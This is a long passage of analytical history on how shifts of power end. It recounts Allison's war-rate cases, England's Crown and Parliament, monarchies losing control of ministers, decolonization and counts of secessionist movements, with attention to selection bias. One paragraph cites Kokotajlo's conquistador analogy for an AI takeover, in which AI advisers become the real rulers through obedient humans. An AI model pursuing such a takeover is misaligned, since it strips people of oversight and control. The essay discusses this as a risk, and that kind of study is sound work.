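The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison included peaceful endings in his list of rivalries, so we can calculate what share of them ended in war. He calls his subject Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve, or 75%, ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's challenge to Portugal, the American challenge to Britain, the Soviet challenge to the United States, and Germany's recent rise past Britain and France. Allison uses these cases to warn about war between the United States and China, and the Belfer Center's *Applied History* (2026) still cites them.

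Allison's 75% is a rate of war between states, which is a different outcome from a seizure of power, so it can't be applied to gradual shifts in who governs. His list is useful here because it is a well-known attempt to get a rate from prominent cases, and because several critics have counted those cases again.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers began with well-known general histories and studies of great-power war. They noted every case of competition between a major rising power and a ruling one that they found in those books, compared the leading accounts of each, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle serious disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They argue that they avoided selection bias by looking for every case instead of drawing a sample.

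Historians are more likely to give a chapter to a rivalry that led to a great war than to one that faded away, so a list drawn from their books can overstate how often rivalries end in war. If the books contained all 12 wars but only one in four of the peaceful cases, the four peaceful cases on the list would represent 16, and the true share of wars would be 43%. The Belfer Center researchers planned a second phase to look for more cases, including regional contests and rivalries between lesser powers.

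Their figures also show how much the two shares discussed earlier can differ. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met their criteria, so a rivalry of this kind lay behind about 6% of the wars, even though most such rivalries ended in war.

### How the share moved

*Destined for War* (MacDougall, 2017), a review of Allison's book of the same name, traces how his list changed. Between 2012 and 2014 Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases, and from 2015 he cited 12 in 16. The book's list keeps the 2015 totals but replaces one peaceful case with another. The project's website also listed 14 candidates for the second phase, seven of which had led to war. Adding all 14 would lower the share of cases that ended in war to 63%.

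Students and faculty at NYU repeated the project with the same question, method and literature. The NYU group found 21 cases, then removed three that it attributed to religious or dynastic conflict and considered a poor guide to the United States and China. Twelve of the remaining 18 had ended in war. A similar exclusion from Harvard's list leaves 10 wars in 14 cases. It necessarily lowers the share of wars, because both of the cases it removes were wars. A researcher who decides what to exclude after seeing the outcomes can shift the result this way unintentionally.

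The NYU group gives more weight to the most recent period, in which no rivalry ended in war, and credits new restraints on states, such as nuclear deterrence and economic ties. The explanation is plausible, but that period had only two rivalries. Even if nothing had changed and two thirds of rivalries still ended in war, both would end peacefully one time in nine.

Steve Chan, a political scientist, argues more broadly that Allison's rules for including cases are unclear. His commentary, *Thucydides’ Trap* (2019), was published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Allison includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. He also includes the war between Russia and Japan, although Chan regards both as rising powers. Allison counts Germany peacefully overtaking Britain and France, but not China overtaking Britain,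 France, Russia and Japan, or Japan overtaking Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

Chan doesn't recalculate the share himself. If each overtaken country is counted separately, his examples add seven peaceful cases and lower the share to 12 in 23. But Allison treated Britain and France as a single case when Germany overtook them. Grouping Chan's examples by rising country in the same way adds only two cases, which makes the share 12 in 18.

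Very few cases meet a stricter definition of a power transition. In a later book on the subject, Chan called the American overtaking of Britain the one clear example in history. Jack Levy, a scholar of the causes of war, disagrees in *Roundtable XII-2*, by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020). He adds two cases, both of which involved wars: England's replacement of the Dutch Republic as the leading naval and commercial power, and the shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe by the end of the Thirty Years' War.

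| Version of the list | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2012–14 | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Allison, from 2015 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| With all 14 candidates for the second phase | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| Harvard's list after the NYU group's exclusions | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| The NYU group's own list after exclusions | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| With Chan's peaceful examples, counted by overtaken country | 12 | 23 | 52% |
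| With Chan's peaceful examples, counted by rising country | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Levy's three clear transitions | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Chan's one clear transition | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In every row but the last, the share is between about a half and three quarters, which is steadier than the criticism might suggest. But most of these versions use largely the same cases, and nearly all the cases were prominent enough to appear in general histories. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about rivalries that historians rarely discuss.

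Allison's sample is also small. Twelve wars in sixteen cases would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 50% to 90%, even if the cases were independent and chosen without bias. They are not independent, since the Habsburgs are a party to three of the first four.

Even a more accurate share would not show that the rise of a rival makes war more likely. We would also need to know how often states went to war when no rival was rising, as in Sekhon's reanalysis of the revolutions. Chan points out that Allison leaves out most of the wars that dominant states fought against weak or declining ones, such as the Opium Wars, so Allison's list can't be used for this comparison. Levy agrees with Chan that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but adds that it could still make war much more likely.

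MacDougall suggests counting how often the rising or the ruling power achieved its aims, instead of how often they fought. That count would be more useful for studying how power shifts end, because war and loss of position don't always occur together. England and the Dutch Republic fought a series of wars between 1652 and 1674, and the Belfer Center researchers judge that Dutch dominance survived them. Britain lost its leading position to the United States without a war.

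### What a short list can establish

A short list is enough to refute the belief that a conqueror must start out with more power than everyone else combined, because a single sound case can show that something is possible. This assumes the cases are as Kokotajlo describes them, so the disputes about disease and weapons bear directly on his argument, but the missing count of failed expeditions does not. Scale may also limit what the cases show, since conquering an empire is a smaller task than conquering the world.

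People can also learn how takeovers work from a biased sample. Cortés and Pizarro each captured a ruler and used his authority to control his subjects. They allied with local groups that had their own quarrels with the empire, and they benefited from claiming to represent a powerful king overseas. Kokotajlo draws on these conquests to suggest that an AI takeover might not look like a war between humans and robots. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, with obedient humans suppressing the rest.

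Testing whether a method like this was decisive also requires cases in which the intended victim blocked it. Kokotajlo later described a possible one. When an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Japanese government already knew from the Dutch that it was coming, and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors. No foreign power conquered Japan, although domestic rivals overthrew its government in 1868. Kokotajlo thought other explanations, such as greater unity in Japan or less greed on the American side, might matter more. One case isn't enough to choose between these explanations, but it is a reason to check, in any gradual power shift, whether the rising party could take hold of the old ruler's authority and govern through it.

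## Parliament and the Crown: one case read three ways

Britain is the usual counterexample to Rome because, in the standard account, its monarchs lost power without anyone marching on the capital. They once chose their own ministers and could govern for years without a parliament, and they lost both powers while keeping the throne. But the full chronology includes a civil war, the execution of one king and the flight of another from a foreign army, and scholars disagree about whether the shift had a decisive event.

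### From civil war to a ceremonial monarchy

In the early seventeenth century, the English king was supposed to pay for ordinary government out of his own lands, customs duties and feudal dues. He called Parliament mainly when he needed extra taxes for a war. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports that Crown lands supplied about half of royal revenue when James I came to the throne in 1603. He and his son Charles I sold the remaining lands to cover yearly shortfalls, so each sale left less income for the next year. They also forced rich subjects to lend. In 1617 the Crown borrowed almost £100,000 for one year and did not repay it until 1628.

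Parliament offered money in exchange for limits on royal power, but Charles tried to rule without Parliament. He did so from 1629 until 1640, when a war with his Scottish subjects left him unable to pay his army. Civil war between king and Parliament followed in 1642. Parliament's army won, and in December 1648 its officers expelled the members who still wanted to negotiate. The remaining members put Charles on trial, had him beheaded in January 1649 and abolished the monarchy. The republic fell apart after the death of its strongman, Oliver Cromwell, and in the Restoration of 1660 a new parliament brought back Charles's son as Charles II.

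His brother James II, a Catholic, succeeded him in 1685. In November 1688 William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic and the husband of James's daughter Mary, landed in England with an army. James fled in December. An elected assembly offered the throne to William and Mary early in 1689, along with a declaration that became the Bill of Rights.

The Crown lost its later powers more quietly. In 1708 Queen Anne became the last monarch to veto a bill, on her ministers' advice. Monarchs still chose ministers, and in 1783 George III dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons and appointed William Pitt, who won the election a few months later. William IV tried the same in 1834 when he dismissed Lord Melbourne, but his new prime minister, Robert Peel, gained seats at an election without winning a majority, and Melbourne was back within five months. No British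 monarch has dismissed a government since. The Crown kept some say in choosing a prime minister when a party had no obvious leader, but lost most of it once the Conservatives began electing their leader in 1965.

### The case for a decisive event in 1688

North and Weingast argue that the settlement after William's invasion limited what the Crown could do. Before it, a king could break an agreement and rely on judges he could dismiss. Afterwards, he needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of taxes or loans, and the judges no longer served at his pleasure. They argue that later kings kept to these limits because Parliament now provided enough tax revenue to govern with, and because the removal of Charles I and James II had made the threat of a third removal believable.

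Their main evidence comes from lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The annual interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. People who had lent to the Stuart kings only reluctantly were now lending far more at falling rates, which suggests they no longer expected the king to cancel his debts at will.

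North and Weingast think the Crown "nearly won". In the 1680s it issued new charters to many of the towns that elected members of Parliament, which let it shut out opponents. Of the 104 members these towns returned in the middle of the decade, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James from the throne. If the trend favored the king in 1687, William's invasion stopped a shift of power toward the Crown rather than completing a slow transfer to Parliament.

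The settlement also did not turn the king into a figurehead. North and Weingast say this themselves, and they place the Crown's real decline in the later eighteenth century. The events of 1783 and 1784 fit this, since George III was still able to replace a government with a parliamentary majority almost a century after the invasion. So 1688 may have decided who controlled money without deciding who controlled ministers.

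Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, makes a narrower case for the same date and supports it better. Parliament had granted Charles II and James II the customs duties for life. It granted them to William for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five years. William therefore always faced a deadline when he would lose over a fifth of his income unless he made another bargain with Parliament.

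Cox measures this pressure as the share of a monarch's income that Parliament could end, counting money that would lapse later for less:

share = T(1 + r)<sup>−n</sup> ÷ (P + T)

Here T is the income that lapses in n years, P is the permanent income and r is the yearly discount rate. William and Mary had about £2.90 million a year. Cox treats £0.69 million of it as permanent, although they had almost no settled income at first. The other £2.21 million could lapse within a year, and at a discount rate of 10% the threat of losing it was worth £2.01 million, or 69% of their income, compared with 7% for James II.

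The loans that Parliament authorised each year also rose, from about 5% of royal income under James to 75% in the first years of William and Mary. An expensive war with France had begun, which may explain the rise, since war can make any ruler more dependent on whoever votes the taxes. Cox replies that Charles II's war with the Dutch had no such effect, and that the figure was still 46% in 1699 and 1700, after the French war had ended.

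Cox doubts that the threat of removing another king mattered much, because it was too dangerous to use in ordinary disputes. Parliament had a more practical option. It could withhold money until the king dismissed a minister, and ministers gradually became answerable for everything the Crown did. William did not accept a parliamentary veto over new public debt until 1693, and Cox extends the settlement to 1706 to include the rules that gave ministers control of spending proposals. This "watershed" therefore lasted 17 years, much longer than the short episode that a decisive event requires.

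### Murrell's search for a break

Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, argues that nothing fundamental changed in 1688. He disputes the belief, common among economists, that far-sighted reformers redesigned England's institutions in the years after the invasion. He tests this belief first by going through the new laws clause by clause to see what was new and what lasted.

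By his count, the Bill of Rights contains fifteen measures. Nine restated existing law, three extended it slightly, and three were new. Two of the new ones concerned religion, including the ban on Catholic monarchs. The third required Parliament's consent for a peacetime army, and William defied it until Parliament used its control over taxes to stop him, as it had done with Charles II in the 1670s. The Act of Settlement of 1701 had nine measures. Five were new, and four of those did not survive. The Act's best-known rule let judges keep their posts during good behaviour, but rulers had already appointed judges on those terms in 57 of the previous 70 years.

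Cox and Murrell disagree about one of these clauses. Murrell classes the ban on raising money without Parliament's grant as ancient law. Cox points out that the Bill of Rights also banned raising money "for longer time" than Parliament had granted, which no earlier statute had done, and thinks those words were the basis for the short grants to William.

Counting precedents can also miss a change in power. A king who could ignore a rule in 1685 but not in 1695 had lost power, even if the rule's wording had not changed for centuries. In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson argue that 1688–89 was a critical change that did lead to parliamentary sovereignty, even though, by Cox's account, they also think the settlement contained few new rules of any importance.

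Murrell's other test is for *structural breaks*, dates at which the average level of a series of figures changes. Suppose the yearly values are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. A single average of 3.5 misses each value by 1.5, so the squared errors add up to 13.5. Letting the average change once, after the third year, removes the error. Real data are messier, so the researcher tries every year, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total error, and checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

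Murrell applied this to 58 series, most covering part of the period from 1640 to 1760. If the settlement had transformed England, the breaks should cluster soon after 1688.

| Estimated date of the break | All series | Statistically significant breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1688 | 29 | 13 |
| 1688–1710 | 18 | 12 |
| After 1710 | 11 | 7 |

Half of the dates fall before the invasion, and by Murrell's calculation the 18 between 1688 and 1710 are no more than chance alone would produce. He concludes that change was gradual and had begun well before the invasion. But the early dates are weaker evidence than they look, because 11 of the 29 lie between 1647 and 1650, close to where most of those series begin, and only one of the 11 is statistically significant. The years from 1688 to 1710 have almost as many significant breaks as the nearly five decades before them, though some bunching in that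 period is unsurprising because Murrell centred the data on 1700 where he could.

The larger difficulty is that most of the series don't measure political power. They cover prices, wages, rents, farm output, beer, exchange rates, patents, published books and the punishment of theft. These are reasonable choices for testing whether a whole society changed, which was Murrell's aim, but wheat prices don't show whether a king could still dismiss a minister. The few series closer to that question, by contrast, show statistically significant increases: acts of Parliament dealing with private estates in 1688, direct taxes in 1689, total government revenue in 1692 and indirect taxes in 1698. Murrell has good evidence that English society did not change on a single date, but who controlled the money could still have changed sharply.

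### Slow realignment, sudden release

Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, combines parts of both views. He agrees with Murrell that institutional change was mostly evolutionary, but adds that it often arrived in discrete events. In his account, powerful people disagreed about the king's powers, foreign policy and, after the Reformation, religion. Coalitions formed and broke up over these issues for years without visible effect, until a shock suddenly made the new alignment matter.

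Koyama traces the alignment before 1688 using the biographies of 750 members of the parliaments of 1679 to 1681, which fought over whether to exclude James from the succession. The Whigs wanted to exclude him, and the Tories defended his right to inherit. Of the 750, 228 also sat in the parliament James called in 1685, and Koyama checked what those 228 did when William invaded.

| Members who sat in both | Supported the revolution | Opposed it | No recorded position |
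|---|---|---|---|
| 66 Tories | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| 36 Whigs | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| 126 with no party | 24 | 25 | 77 |

Among the Tories whose position is known, 55% turned against King James, whose claim their party had defended. Koyama calls this a remarkable rate of defection and considers it decisive. But the figure rests on only 40 people, 22 against 18, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. More than half of all 228 members left no record of their views. Still, James could not withstand losing even a third of his own side. He had also illegally appointed Catholics to military and civil posts, which lost him support in the Church of England.

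Koyama's account helps to explain when a decisive opportunity existed. In 1685 the Duke of Monmouth, an illegitimate son of Charles II, raised thousands of ordinary supporters against James but lost quickly because few powerful people joined him. Three years later James had more than 30,000 soldiers, compared with about 9,000 under Charles, but his officers had become less loyal, and he lost his throne almost without a battle in England. As in Singh's account of coups, the number of troops was a poor guide to whether an attempt would succeed.

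Chance affected the timing. Many Protestants had been willing to wait for James to die, since his heir was his Protestant daughter Mary. In June 1688 his wife gave birth to a son, who would be raised a Catholic. Later that month, seven prominent men, both Whigs and Tories, invited William to invade. Without the birth, the same slow loss of support might have ended in a quiet succession, without an invasion.

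### How the story became peaceful

"Whig history" means telling the British past as steady progress towards liberty and parliamentary government. The historian Herbert Butterfield made the term a criticism in 1931. He objected to judging the past by how far it led to the present, and Møller finds a similar fault in work on medieval parliaments. North and Weingast admit in a footnote that their article contains strong elements of Whig history, because they describe the problems of the seventeenth century as the winners saw them.

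Whig history selects events as well as interpreting them. Blick argues in *Magna Carta and contemporary constitutional change* that the smooth story leaves out a long record of invasion, rebellion and coercion. King John accepted Magna Carta in 1215 because his barons had rebelled, and the pope annulled it within about ten weeks. Foreign troops made the settlement of 1689 possible. The revolution also seems bloodless only if we look at England alone. Supporters of James fought William's forces in Scotland in 1689, and a full-scale war in Ireland lasted until 1691.

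Blick gives another reason why the story sounds continuous. People who wanted new rules usually presented them as old ones, because for centuries tradition was the only respectable basis for a political demand. Some of the continuity in the documents is therefore just presentation. This makes it harder to find decisive events by searching legal texts for innovations, since the drafters had a reason to hide what was new.

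*The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, from the magazine Works in Progress, says that people today remember 1688 for subordinating the monarch to Parliament, which makes it sound like a decisive event. A sceptic who cites Britain as a power shift without a decisive event has to start the story later or treat that year's invasion as a detail.

### When a peaceful concession hides an opportunity

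Even the years after 1689 may be less reassuring than they look. A ruler who expects to lose a fight has a reason to give way first. Suppose the ruler would lose 100 from a successful seizure and 30 from a concession, and that a concession would satisfy the challengers. The ruler does better by conceding whenever the chance of a successful seizure is above 30%. If both sides judge that chance correctly, the strongest challengers get concessions without attempting a seizure, and the recorded attempts come from weaker ones. A period with few seizures could therefore have included many decisive opportunities.

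The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this reasoning to explain why elites gave poorer people the vote. The reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that an unseen threat lay behind a peaceful reform. A fair test is whether those in power conceded more where the threat was greater.

The reform crisis of 1830–32 is such a test. Before it, rich patrons controlled many seats in the House of Commons, while large industrial towns such as Manchester had no members. A bill to change this passed its second reading on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. After a later defeat the government called an election, which reformers won easily. The House of Lords rejected a new version of the bill in October, and riots broke out in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby. In May 1832 the prime minister, Lord Grey, asked William IV to create enough new lords to pass it. The king refused and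 Grey resigned. But the Duke of Wellington could not form a government, and protesters urged people to withdraw their gold from the banks. The king recalled Grey and promised to create the new lords. He never had to, because most of the bill's opponents stayed away from the final vote.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the election of 1831. In the preceding months, farm workers had broken threshing machines and burned hayricks across southern and eastern England in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won there. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so most voters had something to lose from disorder. Those who had seen the violence at first hand were more likely to elect reformers.

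Places with many riots might have favoured reform anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Aidt and Franck addressed this in two ways. They compared each constituency with itself over time, which removes differences that never change. They also used instrumental variables, which isolate variation in riots that should be linked to the vote only through the riots' effect on it. They concluded that political violence affected the result of an election that reform depended on.

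This is good evidence that fear moved voters towards reform, but it doesn't show whether the rioters could have overthrown the government. Aidt and Franck describe newspaper reports from the autumn of 1830 that reflected widespread concern about a joint rising of farm labourers and industrial workers, but most political newspapers supported reform and none seems to have supported revolution. Since a concession requires only that people believe in the threat, the elite may have given way to a danger that was smaller than it seemed.

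Members of Parliament had motives besides fear. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) compares the threat of revolution, public opinion and political advantage as explanations for the one-vote victory in March 1831. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role, and some members also expected to gain politically. A wider survey of the evidence, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues), is more favourable to the threat theory. It reports that credible threats systematically triggered reform in Britain, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

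The Crown's retreat in May 1832 is a clearer case than the voters' choice. William IV tried to keep control by changing his prime minister and gave in only when that failed. The reform then weakened him further. Governments with royal support had almost never lost an eighteenth-century election, partly because patrons controlled so many seats. William dismissed his government in 1834, a tactic that had worked for George III, but it failed because many of those seats were gone.

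### Other monarchies that lost to parliaments

Roger Congleton's book *Perfecting Parliament* (2011) treats the British pattern as common. In his account, Western democracies grew out of governments where a king shared power with a council or parliament, and the balance shifted through many lawful bargains. A king might, for example, give up some authority in return for taxes. Changing economic interests and liberal ideas made such bargains attractive. His detailed histories cover Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States. All six became democracies, so they can't show how often bargaining replaces force.

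Comparing countries also requires specifying which power the monarch lost. Adam Przeworski, Tamar Asadurian and Anjali Bohlken, in *The Origins of Parliamentary Responsibility* (2012), study the rule that a government must resign when it loses the support of parliament. This rule is narrower than "power" in general and easier to date. When seven monarchies are compared by this rule, the endings vary widely.

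| Country | How the monarch lost control of ministers |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | William II accepted a liberal constitution during the European revolutions of 1848. In 1868 a ministry resigned after two early elections had failed to give it a friendly parliament. |
| Norway | An impeachment court removed the prime minister in 1884, and Oscar II then appointed the leader of the opposition. |
| Denmark | Christian IX accepted a ministry from the elected majority in 1901, after resisting for decades. |
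| Sweden | Gustav III ended a period of parliamentary rule by a coup in 1772, and officers deposed his son in 1809. Gustaf V accepted a ministry based on the elected majority in 1917. |
| France | Charles X tried to overrule the elected chamber by decree in 1830 and lost his throne after three days of street fighting. |
| Germany | The chancellor became answerable to parliament in October 1918, as the country was losing the war. A revolution ended the monarchy less than two weeks later. |
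| Japan | A new constitution took effect in 1947 under American occupation. |

The Dutch, Norwegian and Danish cases support Congleton, although 1848 looks like another concession under threat. In Germany and Japan, military defeat was decisive, so those transfers were neither purely lawful bargains nor seizures by a parliament. Sweden's last step was peaceful but followed two coups.

In France in 1830 and Sweden in 1772, the monarch tried to take control by force. Gustav III succeeded in Sweden, and royal power recovered for a generation. Someone who watches only the side gaining power for signs of a seizure would miss both attempts.

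### The British case under three time windows

Anyone who includes Britain in a count of gradual power shifts has to decide when the case begins and ends. Three defensible choices of dates lead to three different conclusions about how the shift ended.

| Years observed | What happened | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1603–1660 | Parliament's army defeated the king, and its officers and their allies abolished the monarchy. The monarchy returned eleven years later. | Reversal |
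| 1603–1689 | William's invasion drove out James II, who had not agreed to go, and Parliament set terms for his successors. | Seizure |
| 1689–1965 | The Crown stopped vetoing bills, lost the ability to dismiss governments and finally lost any real choice of prime minister. | Absorption with no datable end |

The middle row requires a further judgement because the seizure was carried out by a Dutch army, not by Parliament, which James had dissolved in 1687. A coder who counts only seizures by the rising party might record a decisive event instead, and one who accepts that the Crown was gaining power in the 1680s might record a reversal.

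The sceptics' version of Britain is the last row. It is accurate for the period it covers, but the years before may have shaped that period. If North and Weingast are right that the fate of two kings kept their successors in line, the quiet centuries after 1689 depended partly on earlier seizures, and starting the count in 1689 would mean treating the after-effects of those seizures as evidence that seizures are unnecessary. If Cox is right that Parliament's control of money restrained later monarchs, the peace owes less to fear of another removal, though Parliament gained much of that control in the months after an invasion.

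## Colonial independence and secession: cases and counts

Sceptics who cite the British Parliament usually cite negotiated decolonization as well. One advantage over a single case like Britain's is that there are enough colonies and independence movements to count. Several researchers have counted them, and they put the share of cases without violence anywhere from about 40% to over 90%, depending mostly on which cases they include.

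### Canada and Australia

In Canada and Australia, power moved from London to local governments over more than a century, and those governments never seized it. British governors originally chose their own ministers. From 1848 in Canada, and from 1855 in most of the Australian colonies, they had to accept ministers supported by an elected assembly. The Canadian colonies began to federate in 1867 and the Australian colonies federated in 1901, but London still controlled their foreign policy. When Britain declared war on Germany in 1914, both countries were automatically at war too.

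The law changed later than the practice. In the Statute of Westminster of 1931, the British Parliament gave up making laws for the dominions, its self-governing colonies, unless they asked for them. Canada requested an exception because its federal and provincial governments couldn't agree on how to amend their constitution, and amendments went through London until the Canada Act of 1982. Australia did not adopt the main parts of the statute until 1942. Britain could still in theory make laws for the Australian states until the Australia Acts of 1986, which also ended appeals from state courts to judges in London.

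Historians can therefore defend several dates of independence.

| Test of independence | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers depend on an elected local assembly | 1848 | 1855 |
| London needs the national government's consent to make laws for it | 1931 | 1942, backdated to 1939 |
| The country makes its own declaration of war | 1939 | 1941 |
| The British Parliament gives up its last power to make laws for the country | 1982 | 1986 |

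In 1999 Australia's High Court ruled that Britain was a foreign power and had been since 1986 at the latest, but it did not say when Britain had become one. Britain had usually stopped using a legal power before giving it up, so this case counts as absorption with no datable end, even though both sides agreed to each legal step.

Armed rebellions broke out in Canada in 1837 and 1838, a decade before Britain conceded control over ministers, so this case may be another concession under threat. The relative peace also extended only to the British government and the settlers. Colonial governments took land and self-rule from Indigenous peoples, often by force, so someone who treated Indigenous nations as the old holders of power would record a very different ending. An appendix to a recent data set on colonial wars, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, groups Canada and Australia with the European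 states that fought such wars.

### Ghana and Algeria

Ghana, then the Gold Coast, has a clear date of independence, 6 March 1957. In 1948 police in Accra fired on a march of former soldiers, and riots followed. Britain introduced a new constitution, and in 1951 Kwame Nkrumah's party won the election while he was in prison. The governor released him to lead the government. Britain set the date for independence after another election in 1956.

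In Algeria, which France had ruled since 1830, the National Liberation Front began an armed revolt in November 1954. After more than seven years of war, French and Algerian negotiators agreed in March 1962 on a ceasefire and a referendum, and Algeria became independent that July. The war had forced France to negotiate. Although this is a case of an empire ending in war, it is a poor example of how gradual power shifts end, because French officials and settlers had kept control of the government and little power had shifted before the fighting.

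Dates of independence are disputed outside the dominions too. Ziltener and Künzler, in *Impacts of Colonialism* (2013), date the end of colonial rule to when most of the indigenous population regained full control of internal and foreign affairs. Egypt was formally independent from 1922, but they choose 1956, when British troops had left and Egypt took over the Suez Canal. They date Indonesia's independence to 1949 in their text and the end of colonial rule there to 1962 in their table. For South Africa, which became a dominion like Canada, they choose 1994, when white minority rule ended. Their rule is hard to apply to Canada or Australia, where the settlers became the majority.

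Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, go further and reject "flag independence" as the decisive break with colonial rule. A new state could have its own flag and government while foreign firms controlled its economy and colonial forms of authority continued. For a study of power shifts, the date of independence is only a first estimate of when control changed hands.

### What the colonial counts measure

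Ziltener, Künzler and Walter (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Colonialism*, coded 83 countries in Africa and Asia for violence during decolonization. They counted armed suppression of riots, strikes, demonstrations or isolated attacks as moderate violence, and a war of independence as massive violence. Ghana, the standard example of a negotiated transfer, probably belongs in the moderate group because of the shootings in 1948.

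The article does not report how many countries fall into each group. The University of Zurich's *Level of Colonial Violence (VIOL)* explains that the lowest group combines countries that had no colonial violence with countries to which the question does not apply. The 83 include Japan and Thailand, which no empire ever governed as a colony, so a count of peaceful decolonizations should exclude them.

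Ziltener and colleagues report how the colonial administration changed hands in 83 countries. In 52 of them (63%), the transfer was planned and very gradual, or the question did not apply. In 16 it was short but free of conflict, and in 15 it was quick and disorderly. Seven of the 83 countries were never fully colonized. If all seven are in the first group, removing them lowers that group's share to 45 of 76, or 59%.

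This measures administrative order, which can differ from peace. Guinea voted for immediate independence from France in 1958, and the French responded by withdrawing civil servants and removing government files. The handover was chaotic even though the vote was peaceful. In Malaya, by contrast, Britain fought a communist insurgency for years, yet 44.5% of the country's civil servants were still British just after independence.

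In *Decolonization*, Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) describe orderly exits as much rarer, occurring "only in a few instances". They mean that empires seldom left according to their own plan. Nearly all colonial experts of the time, for example, expected European rule in Africa to last. The two descriptions are compatible, because a colonial power could lose control of the timetable and still hand over offices in an orderly way.

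*Letting Go Without a Fight* (Goldsmith and He, 2008) compares the risk of war between an empire and its colony under different conditions from 1900 to 1994, rather than looking for the usual ending. Democratic empires were significantly less likely to fight, mainly, it seems, because their institutions limited what leaders could do. War was more likely when the colony's power was close to the empire's, but less likely when the empire was in decline. If these findings are right, the risk depends on how the balance of power is changing, and a weakening ruler may give up without a fight.

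To count all the endings, a researcher would first need a list of colonies compiled without regard to how they became independent. Hensel's *The ICOW Colonial History Data Set* comes close. It gives the colonial rulers and other former dependencies of every state that was in the international system at any time between 1816 and 2018. Canada is on such a list even though it never fought for independence. But the data set leaves out territories that never became states, so a researcher would have to find the failed attempts elsewhere.

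### Movements that succeeded and movements that failed

Griffiths lists 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011, including those that failed, and treats colonies seeking independence as one kind of secession. To qualify, a movement must last at least a week, involve at least 100 people, claim at least 100 square kilometres, have a flag and declare independence. In the draft paper *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Griffiths and Wasser use 315 of these movements from 1900 to 2006 and count a movement as violent if the fighting killed at least 25 people.

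They divide the movements into three groups. The first is overseas colonies that qualified for independence under the rules the United Nations adopted in 1960. Those rules favoured whole colonies over the peoples inside them, so Uganda qualified but the kingdom of Buganda, within it, did not. The second is other overseas territories, including colonies that sought independence before 1960. The third is regions joined by land to the rest of the state.

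| Group | Movements | Violent | Violent movements that succeeded | Non-violent movements that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies with a legal route to independence | 58 | 5 (9%) | 100% | 100% |
| Other overseas territories | 54 | 13 (24%) | 46% | 39% |
| Regions joined by land | 203 | 111 (55%) | 14% | 22% |

Colonies in the first group rarely needed to fight because international law supported their independence. Governments had more reason to resist when a neighbouring region wanted to leave, and those movements had no comparable legal route. The 9% figure is therefore a poor guide to shifts in which the old holder of power faces no outside pressure to give it up.

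Of all 315 movements in the same data, 186 (59%) were non-violent. Of the about 115 that succeeded, 89 (77%) were non-violent. A list of new states includes only the successes, so it makes independence movements look more peaceful than they were overall.

Griffiths and Wasser also leave out cases they call "graduation", such as Australia and Barbados, where the imperial power was helping to create the new state and nobody needed a campaign. This exclusion makes sense in a study of whether violence helps movements succeed, but it removes the quietest transfers, which are the sceptics' best examples. A count of gradual power shifts would have to include them.

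### The peaceful movements that older lists missed

So far, the evidence for a bias towards dramatic cases has been indirect or based on assumed numbers, but researchers have measured this bias for separatist movements. In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) searched for every movement since 1945 in which an organization linked to an ethnic or regional group demanded more self-rule from a state. They used encyclopedias of separatism, news archives and specialist studies of particular countries. They included movements seeking anything from more local autonomy to full independence, but left out anti-colonial movements, partly because information on them was harder to find.

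They then compared their results with Minorities at Risk, a data set that many earlier studies had relied on. For 1945 to 2006, the older list had 177 movements in 81 countries, while Sambanis and colleagues found 459 in 118. They also judged that 14 of the older entries did not belong, so the older list had missed nearly 300 movements. Some of the gap arises because the new list splits groups more finely. For example, it has five Native American movements in the United States, while the older list has one. But they attribute most of the gap to coding errors.

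Violent movements made up 58% of the older list and 32% of the new one. The comparison below converts these percentages into approximate counts.

| | Older list | New list | Older count as a share of the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent movements | 102 | 148 | 69% |
| Non-violent movements | 75 | 311 | 24% |

A violent movement was about 2.9 times as likely as a non-violent one to appear on the older list (the fame ratio). Specialists compiled that list using written rules, so the ratio could well be higher for the cases people remember.

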